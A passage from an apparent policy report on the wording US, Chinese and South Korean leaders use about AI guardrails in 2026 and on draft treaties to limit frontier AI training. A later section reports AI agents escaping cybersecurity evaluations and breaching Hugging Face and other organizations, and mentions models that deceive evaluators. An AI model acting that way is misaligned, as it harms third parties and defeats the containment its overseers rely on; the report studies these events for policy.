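| The new term | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Limits on training | None | None |

The Chinese name in the table comes from ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's remarks on September 28, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China was giving Trump face, in Goffman's sense, and lost nothing by doing so. Trump could post that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and China neither confirmed nor denied it.

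This constructive ambiguity is harmless for now because both governments must act the same way under either name. It could become a problem if a later US president dropped Trump's broader usage for the technical one, in which superintelligence means a system that surpasses people in every intellectual field. That president could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover ordinary AI systems. Drafters could prevent this by defining the term once, in a text that both governments publish.

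The White House also changed how it described the US relationship with China. In the May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), it based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September it added "respect" and put it first. The addition suits Beijing, which wants other countries to treat it as an equal in writing the rules for AI, and it does not commit Washington to any specific action.

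### From "hoax" to guardrails

In September, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump said of fears that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On September 24, the day of his White House talks with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cited a Bloomberg report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit ended without a major breakthrough.

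*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on the day of the White House talks that the two governments were already discussing safeguards in private. Their officials had met shortly before Xi arrived, and Bessent called the earlier talks "very successful".

Trump's public language softened after the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost both houses of Congress. CBS interviewed him three days after the vote and broadcast the interview on November 8. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as quoted in The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he objected to rules that might leave America in "a deep second position" while China, he claimed, had no guardrails.

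That last claim is wrong. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes binding Chinese rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Some services need a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Trump's argument against American rules depends on his mistake, because if Chinese companies already work under rules, American rules need not put the United States second.

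At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump called AI almost entirely positive but said its negative side needed great care. He then said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it and would not let anyone smother it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The next day, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

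His wording helps explain how he could say all this without appearing to reverse himself. A guardrail keeps a car on the road without slowing it down, so a president who refuses to let anyone smother the technology can still accept one. The word "globalist" rules out an international regulator but not necessarily a deal between two governments. His complaint about second place is an objection to unequal limits, so a limit that bound China equally would address it, though his critics could still say that he had let the technology be smothered.

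Trump had chosen the name "super intelligence" to make AI sound more impressive, but on November 20 he used it as a reason for caution, saying, "Problem is, it may be too super." This is close to the new-information explanation that did well in the survey experiments, but Trump did not identify any new information in the remarks KJZZ quotes.

Trump may also have had less to fear from voters by then. According to KJZZ, voters from both parties had shown in the midterms that they opposed unlimited growth in data centers, and a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. If much of the public wants AI restrained, a leader who accepts a limit is like the president who dropped an unpopular tariff threat. But Trump was still promising to build more data centers and to stop American companies from building them abroad.

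### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

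The first description applies to every military decision an AI system makes, while the second applies only to major actions and does not say which actions are major. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each strike or that one approved the whole operation the day before. By the test in the first section, this ambiguity is a loophole because it concerns what each military may do.

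China's published account differs again. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That wording does not mention the military or describe an agreement. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

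One advantage of human involvement as a formula is that it has already outlasted one president. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's government now claims a broader version as one of the main achievements of his trip. The principle survived the change of government partly because leaders give up little by accepting it, since none has promised voters that machines will run the country's wars.

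Bessent defended the agreement by saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A leader who separates a limit from the race keeps the prestige pledge intact and has no reversal to explain. This argument works well for rules on who authorizes an attack or how governments report accidents. It would not work for limits on frontier training, because the two countries are competing to train more capable models.

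BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks, but there is no sign that the two governments agreed on the phrase. It seems to condense Trump's description to NBC of his conversation with Xi. According to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters, Trump said they considered guardrails a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When NBC asked what that meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

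Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written text in Shenzhen that they called a peace declaration. According to Realitatea's Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, its four points cover strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, and none covers AI.

On November 16, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. This was the measure that autumn that most directly affected training. Bessent said China could still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under license but had ordered few. Chip controls let an American president say he is slowing China rather than the United States. They also give Beijing reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is another attempt to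 hold China back.

### Why company leaders say "pace"

American company leaders, meanwhile, used a different word, "pace". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. They argued that developers might need to slow their work if models became more capable than existing safeguards could handle.

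Under Amodei's proposal, as Zhao explains it, an independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee, including to training. Checkpoints would take effect if a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. The restraint is conditional, since the laboratory keeps going until test results justify stopping.

The choice of "pace" over "pause" probably has several causes. A pause has a start date, and a company that pauses alone can expect to fall behind. The best-known call for a pause was an open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The leading laboratories carried on. Pacing is a matter of degree, so a chief executive can support it while telling investors and employees that the company still means to lead.

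The same flexibility makes the word nearly useless as a limit, because a company could train a larger model every few months and still say that it was pacing itself. The evaluators and checkpoints would limit development, but only if outsiders could see the thresholds and knew what had to happen when a model crossed one. A government that adopted the word without these arrangements would meet the first test, acceptance at home, but not the second, which requires a real and checkable limit.

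Neither government accepted the idea, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Trump had told Huang that critics of AI were playing into the hands of those who did not want it to happen, possibly including China. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit".

### Human control without a slowdown

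Beijing's hostility to pacing may seem odd, because Xi had been asking for safeguards all autumn. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump was resisting curbs. Xi repeated the phrase in Shenzhen.

The two positions are compatible because a government can demand human control of AI and still train the most capable models it can, as fast as it can. Calling for human control also lets Xi sound more responsible than Trump without giving anything up, which is a version of presenting restraint as leadership.

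Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium, thinks that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Zhao's account of Chinese policy supports her first point. A national standards committee has published a safety framework that covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments and improve themselves, which are much the same dangers that worry American laboratories. But the framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules do not require a laboratory to host an independent evaluator while it trains a model.

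The source of the proposal probably mattered as much as its content. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) writes that Amodei's essay described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. On September 14, Guo responded with what Lim calls a sharp rebuke. No Chinese official could endorse a limit framed this way without accepting that his own government was the danger, so the essay fails the third test, which requires wording the other side can also accept. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards.

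China also wants the United Nations to have a central role, as Guo said when he welcomed the dialogue with Washington. This position is close to what Trump calls "globalist". UN endorsement would help Xi present a limit as China's contribution to world order, but it would give Trump's supporters a reason to reject the limit. The two governments would probably need a bilateral text that each could connect to a different larger purpose. China could then report the text to the UN, and the United States could ignore that step.

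### Preparing for limits or replacing them

The statements of 2026 could be preparing both publics for a real limit or substituting for one. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to rule out a slowdown by the two leaders.

The hopeful reading has some support. Within about two months Trump went from calling fears of AI a hoax to announcing joint guardrails, and he suffered no obvious political harm. The incident channel could also force both governments to develop abilities that a training limit would require, since a government can't verify such a limit if it can't find out what happened in its own laboratories. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have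 to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this.

Washington and Moscow followed this order during the Cold War. They agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. They had already been negotiating over tests for years, so the example shows only that crisis communication and a limit can go together. No comparable negotiation over AI training was under way in 2026.

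The skeptical reading fits better with what the governments did. KJZZ reported that the November trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing.

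Friendly wording may also reduce the pressure for a limit. In the first section's model, part of a leader's benefit (B) from an agreement is credit for dealing with a danger. If Trump and Xi can get that credit by announcing undefined guardrails, a binding agreement offers them less. Nixon got public credit for renouncing biological weapons without securing inspections, but he did end an American program, whereas neither Trump nor Xi gave up any AI training for the credit he claimed in 2026.

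On balance, the skeptical reading better describes events up to late November. The hopeful one is still possible, because neither leader's wording rules out all limits. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A shared definition of a reportable incident, or a law requiring companies to report one, would be much stronger evidence of preparation than another announcement of guardrails.

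## Which formulas could fit an agreement to forgo frontier training

The 2026 talks did not limit AI training, but researchers have already drafted agreements that would. Frontier training means training models that match or exceed the most capable yet built. A country that gave it up would still have its existing models, its data centers and most of its AI industry, and its leader would have to base any public defense of the agreement on what the country kept.

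### What the drafts would take away

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their draft measures training in FLOP, the arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model.

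| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

By 2025, developers had already trained models with more compute than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Countries that signed could keep running such models but could not train them again. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to be housed in a monitored facility, though its owner could keep it.

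The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban extends to designing better AI chips and improving how factories make them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged".

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then add secure channels, confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate the training limit in the third stage and apply it in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. A leader could point to the sixth stage to say that the country has postponed superintelligence rather than renounced it.

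States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment and could face sanctions. If one of these states seemed about to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centers as a last resort. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council governing the agreement, and each would have a veto.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder bargain called the Secure Chips Agreement. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency found that it was regulating frontier training properly. Its leader could say that the national program was continuing under supervision, which is much easier to defend at home, but the state would not be forgoing frontier training. The scheme is more useful here as a way to enforce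 a limit, because five producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the chip supply chain.

### How the limit would end

A leader will want to know when the country can resume frontier training. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for an answer in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified what would show that the treaty had served its purpose and could end. Their exit provisions dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early.

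Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real danger
- preservation of sovereignty, or whether a state can still act on its own judgment
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
- precedent in earlier agreements

That is also Finke's tentative order of importance. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not track the danger, while progress in safety research does but is harder to measure.

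Finke therefore recommends a combination. The limit would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period to give members time to respond if an outsider started building a frontier data center, since the fastest construction of one so far took about four months.

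The fixed term and the withdrawal clause let leaders save face, as similar provisions did in earlier treaties. A leader who wants to keep the limit can also cite the new organization's findings to defend it against critics.

Leaving the conditions for later is risky, though. Iran's 2004 suspension failed partly because the parties hadn't agreed on what would let Iran start again. Under Finke's plan, one unwilling government could also end the limit by refusing to approve either the conditions or an extension. A safer version would keep the limit in force until a party gave notice.

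Scher and colleagues' agreement is much harder to leave. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. Before leaving, a state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A leader could still quote the clause that allows withdrawal to protect the country's "supreme interests", but an opponent could point to the next paragraph, which requires the country to give up its hardware first.

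### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have both promised to lead the world in AI. Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that made it US policy to sustain and strengthen American dominance in AI. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The lines in this table are invented examples of what each leader could say under each formula.

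| Formula | Washington | Beijing | Results on the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | "Our own tests found a danger nobody had seen." | "Incidents abroad show why AI must stay under human control." | Works at home if the evidence is recent. Beijing's version blames American companies. A successor can cite newer findings. |
| Leadership | "Only the leader could call a halt, and we called it." | "A responsible major country puts humanity first." | Popular at home, but both claim the credit. Gives neither a reason to insist on inspections. |
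| Reciprocal | "China stops too, and our inspectors are there to see it." | "Both countries accept the same limit as equals." | Each can accept the other's line. Inspection becomes a selling point. A successor may complain that the starting points were unequal. |
| Conditional | "If they cheat, we start again." | "We will keep the limit as long as the Americans do." | Strong at home. Needs a narrow condition, or a successor will find a pretext. |
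| Temporary | "We are taking five years to get this right." | "Safety first, then the next stage of development." | Easy for both to accept. May lapse under a successor who does nothing. |
| Reserved right | "We gave up no right to build anything." | "China's right to develop technology is unaffected." | The two lines fit together. Risky if each side can use the right within days. |
| Brokering | "I made a deal nobody else could make." | "China brought the world to the table." | Rival claims to authorship. The American credit leaves office with the president. |
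| Outside cover | "The best scientists in both countries asked for this." | "The United Nations has endorsed the limit." | UN endorsement helps in Beijing and hurts in Washington. |

Secret terms have no line because they do not suit a continuing limit.

The reciprocal formula fits best. It answers Trump's objection to coming second, and it gives both leaders a reason to want inspections. Both countries would face the same ceiling, but each could keep running the models it already had, and Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. A president could therefore tell Americans that the agreement locks in their lead, while Xi could tell his public that the ceiling binds both countries equally. A president would get less support from Scher and colleagues, who list among their agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

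These descriptions differ on what the limit means for each country's rank, but they require the same conduct. By the first section's rule, that makes the ambiguity part of the formula, not a loophole. The gap between models could become a grievance in China, as the 5:5:3 naval ratio did in Japan, but a difference of a few months is harder to put in a headline.

The draft's governing council suits both leaders fairly well. Beijing would get the equal role it wants in writing the rules, and Washington could veto anything that looked like "globalist" regulation. The draft also addresses Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which Beijing would not accept as a party. Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest doing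 the same for AI, so that the limit covers Taiwan's factories without anyone having to say whether Taiwan is a state.

The preamble would have to change because it describes the parties as "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Trump called such fears a hoax in September 2026. The limit would work just as well under a preamble about human control, a phrase Xi already uses. Drafters could also borrow from the Antarctic Treaty and state that nothing in the agreement affects any party's view of how dangerous AI is or any claim to develop it later. A president who still thought the fears exaggerated could then sign without contradicting himself.

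On-site approval would be the hardest term for either government to defend at home. Chinese inspectors would check that the code for a medium-sized training run at an American company used only approved methods, and American inspectors would do the same in China. Leaders could reasonably answer that the other country admits inspectors too, but critics would still say that the government had invited spies. Lowering the limit to ban all runs above 10²² FLOP would avoid these approval visits, but it would prohibit much more training.

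### Whether the 2026 incidents count as new information

In the survey experiments, citing new information protected leaders who changed course better than other explanations did. The incidents of 2026 look like good candidates for leaders to cite. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

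These events came after the leaders' pledges, and an outside group had examined the most serious one. They involved real victims, so opponents could not dismiss them as speculation. But Trump called the fears a hoax two months after the Hugging Face attack, so he could hardly say that the attack had changed his mind. He would need to cite a later event, or a later finding about the earlier ones.

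The incidents also support several policies besides a training limit. A critic could say that the companies should build better test environments, since the agents escaped from evaluations that were supposed to contain them. To justify a limit on training, a leader would need evidence that more capable models would be harder to control and that better containment would not be enough. This evidence would be most useful as a joint finding by American and Chinese evaluators, because neither government could then blame the danger on the other's incompetence.

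The same kind of news can also lead a country to pursue frontier training. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats as a reason for a new frontier program. If dangerous models already exist abroad, a government without one may conclude that it needs its own. New information therefore helps a country in the middle of the field justify forgoing frontier training only after the leading countries have agreed to stop.

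### States that promised a high rank

Other governments have promised less than first place. The UAE aims to be a leading country in AI by 2031. France announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in February 2025, and India is supporting domestic companies that build their own models. Some of these plans aim for sovereign AI, meaning models that a country controls and no foreign supplier can switch off.

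A smaller promise is easier to reinterpret. But these governments cannot claim to have ended the race, and under Scher and colleagues' draft they would at first have no vote on the rules. The lines below are also invented.

| Formula | What such a government could say | Results on the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| New information | "The leaders lost control of their systems, so we will not copy them." | Good at home. Insults the suppliers whose models the country still needs. |
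| Leadership | "We lead in using AI well." | Fits the limit, and others can accept it. A successor can keep saying it. |
| Reciprocal | "The great powers have stopped, so they are not pulling away." | Persuasive if inspections are credible. Draws attention to the better models they keep. |
| Conditional | "We stop as long as no neighbor gets better terms." | Good at home. One exception can spread to other countries. |
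| Temporary | "Our frontier program is on hold." | Good at home. Keeps staff and hardware ready for a successor to restart. |
| Reserved right | "We keep our right to sovereign AI and use it below the ceiling." | Acceptable abroad. The limit stays clear because it is a number. |
| Brokering | "We helped write the rules." | Works only if the country really had a part in writing them. |
| Outside cover | "An international body set one limit for everyone." | Fails at home if the inspectors are only American and Chinese. |

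The reserved right is the best of these formulas for a sovereign-AI pledge. Such a pledge is mostly about control, and a country that forgoes frontier training can still control small models, the data that go into them and the machines that run them. The UAE has already agreed to forgo comparable activities in nuclear energy. If a neighbor gets looser terms, an AI version of the equal-terms clause in the UAE's nuclear agreement should restore equality by tightening the neighbor's terms.

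France and India would object mainly to their place in the agreement. France is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and Scher and colleagues accept that such states will join only if the terms serve their interests. India never joined the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, so "NPT for AI" would be a poor label to use with India. Belfield admits that the scheme could draw the same complaint about an unfair divide, and expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chip imports.

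### South Korea: what it promised and what it would lose

President Lee Jae Myung's government took office promising to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers, a goal that looked rather reckless at the time, according to *'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제* (윤, 2026). In June 2025 the government began a project to build national models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

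By August 2026 the science ministry could claim third place. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the best Korean model scored 47 on an index of model performance, 16 points behind the world leader. That is about 75 percent of the leader's 63, so on this rough measure the country had reached its promised rank but still fell short of the performance it had promised.

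Lee's language has grown more ambitious since. In July he vowed to turn the country from a follower into a global leader, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). On November 28 he called the technology race a "war without gunfire" and warned that falling one step behind "could condemn us to forever playing catch-up", as quoted in Kim's *Lee vows to make AI data centers driving force of regional development*. If he signed a limit, an opponent would quote that warning against him.

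Korea's main loss would be the new frontier program, which is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Korea would also have to drop the 95 percent target, because its developers could not train at the scale needed to meet it. An agreement reached before then would be easier to accept, because no company would yet have staff and contracts that depended on the program.

### What South Korea could still promise

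Applications are the strongest fallback. The draft encourages them, and Bae has described the national model project as a way to expand the use of AI in industry and the public sector. The government has also shown that it values more than raw performance. In its August evaluation, benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, and the judgments of experts and users made up the rest. It eliminated Motif Technologies even though the company's model was the best from any country outside the United States and China.

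Much of the spending could continue as well. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026), Lee used his budget speech on November 2 to ask for 21.3 trillion won for AI and three "megaprojects", which include semiconductors and physical AI (systems that control robots and other machines). According to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges support for software industry to build AI powerhouse* (2026), he promised at the end of the month to support the software industry so that the country could become a "global AI powerhouse". He could have made the same promise under a training limit.

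Data centers could also keep operating, subject to inspection. GS Group is building a 2.4-gigawatt campus in the eastern city of Donghae at a cost of up to 120 trillion won, according to Qazinform's *South Korea's Lee pledges all-out efforts to lead AI race*. The campus could run existing models for Korean and foreign customers.

Chips are a weaker fallback for South Korea than they seem, because the draft bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Samsung and SK Hynix could go on making their current products, but a memory-chip company that could not improve its products would lose much of its reason to invest. South Korea would have to bargain for compensation or a narrower ban, perhaps one that allowed improvements to chips for phones and cars. Its right to leave would also be nearly worthless under the draft, because leaving would mean giving up the factories'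 advanced equipment.

Access to other countries' models is the hardest promise to make credible. AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) reports that Lee met the heads of leading AI developers in San Francisco in July, so the commercial contacts exist. But in August the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, cited other countries' export controls as a reason for South Korea to have its own models. An agreement that replaced Korean models with foreign ones would create the dependence he was warning about. The draft does not help, because it gives parties access to models they did not train only if the owner agrees.

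A guarantee would therefore have to be in the text. It could require the leading countries to license their existing models for use on Korean machines, so that nobody abroad could turn them off. South Korea could also adapt existing open models with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. That would fit the advice of Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who, according to The Korea Times, recommends that the government consider upgrading existing models.

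Lee's acceptance speech, in Sebenius's sense, might run like this:

> We promised that Korea would be among the three leading AI powers, and this year we reached third place. The two countries ahead of us have agreed to stop, and we will stop with them, as one of the countries that wrote the rules. The money for the frontier program will go to factories, hospitals and robots, where our companies can win. We also have a written guarantee that the best existing models will run here, on our own machines.

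The speech is believable only if South Korea has a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues allow for more members, including states with "specific leverage over AI development", which a major chip producer has. A seat would also let Lee keep another promise from November 28, that South Korea would be a country that "sets global standards". Without a seat, the opposition's most damaging question would be why American and Chinese inspectors may approve or refuse Korean training runs while no Korean inspects theirs.

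With the seat and the guarantee, the formula does reasonably well on the four tests. The public would keep most of what it was promised, and inspectors could check the ceiling in Korean data centers as they would anywhere else. Washington and Beijing could accept the speech because neither loses anything by it. The formula is less certain to survive a change of government. A later president could revive the race language, although companies that had moved into applications would have less reason to support him.

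### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT, and Belfield compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on a scarce input that outsiders can track. AI looks easier to control in one respect. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

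But the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium is fixed by physics and will be the same in twenty years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a run of *C* FLOP would then achieve what once took

C × 3^t

After five years, the length of Finke's first phase, the factor is 243. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of signing. According to Belfield, no run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP as of 2024. A leader could truthfully say that the limit had not changed, even though it would prevent less and less over time.

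The ban on research is meant to prevent this. It is harder to enforce than a ceiling on computation, because a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery. The draft also lets officials lower the ceiling, but every reduction would look like a new concession and reopen the argument at home. A schedule of reductions written into the agreement would be better, because a leader would have to defend it only once.

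Countries would also keep their chips. The table starts from Scher and colleagues' figures for how long different clusters need to reach the ceiling at full theoretical speed. The last column applies five years of the threefold yearly improvement.

| Cluster size (H100 chips) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 42 seconds |
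| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.2 hours |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 hours |
| 16 | 2 years | 3 days |

Real runs take longer, since chips rarely work at full speed. Models trained above the ceiling already exist, so passing it would not itself be a disaster. A run 100 times larger is more worrying, and 100,000 chips at half speed would finish it in a little over three weeks.

A country that reserves the right to train frontier models and already has the data centers is closer to Iran, with its stock of 60 percent uranium, than to the UAE, which has never built an enrichment plant. Finke's four months' notice would give members time to respond to an outsider that still had to build a data center. It would help much less against a member that already had one and skipped the notice. Scher and colleagues mention a drastic remedy, in which American and Chinese officials install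 switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. That would make the limit enforceable, but each leader would have to tell the public that a rival could disable the country's chips.

Private companies hold most of the AI capability, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and signed the treaties that limited them. This helps a leader, who can say that he is restraining companies and not the nation. But the companies can organize against the agreement, and they have secrets to protect. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their secrets. AI developers would have more to lose, because inspectors would see their training code and data.

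Researchers' know-how is a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Governments can interview them and offer them other work, as an international center did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But those scientists were barely paid after their government collapsed. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and a country outside the agreement would be glad to hire them.

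### Whether material incentives decide anyway

A skeptic could accept all this and still say that the wording hardly matters, because governments will stop frontier training if they come to fear it or if others penalize refusal heavily enough, and will find the wording afterward. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They write that the political will does not yet exist and expect it to come from a better understanding of the danger. To persuade reluctant countries, they rely on access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

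In the first section's model, wording decides the outcome only when the benefit of the agreement (B) exceeds the material loss (L) by less than the audience cost (A). The skeptic is right about all other cases.

Material incentives alone may persuade a country that imports its chips to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement offers benefits of 5 against a material loss of 6 and an audience cost of 4. The leader would refuse, even if better wording removed the audience cost. If staying out also meant losing chip imports worth 8, signing would bring a net gain of 5 + 8 − 6 − 4 = 3, and he would sign without any face-saving formula. Nobody can put that kind of pressure on the United States. China already lives under chip controls, so the threat of more would move it less, and an offer to relax them might move it further.

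But pressure is poor at keeping a limit in place. A government that signed only to get chips will look for ways out once it can make its own or buy them elsewhere. Japan had good material reasons to accept the naval ratio, but the ratio still became a cause for those who wanted to leave the treaty. South Korea's leaders might sign an agreement under threat of losing access to foreign models and chipmaking tools. If that agreement gave South Korea no seat and no right to inspect the countries inspecting it, the next nationalist candidate would have a campaign issue.

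The skeptic has a stronger case about Washington and Beijing. In late 2026 neither government behaves as if stopping would leave it better off, so for them B is probably still below L. Better wording cannot change that, but evidence about the danger might, as might inspections good enough to convince each side that the other had stopped.
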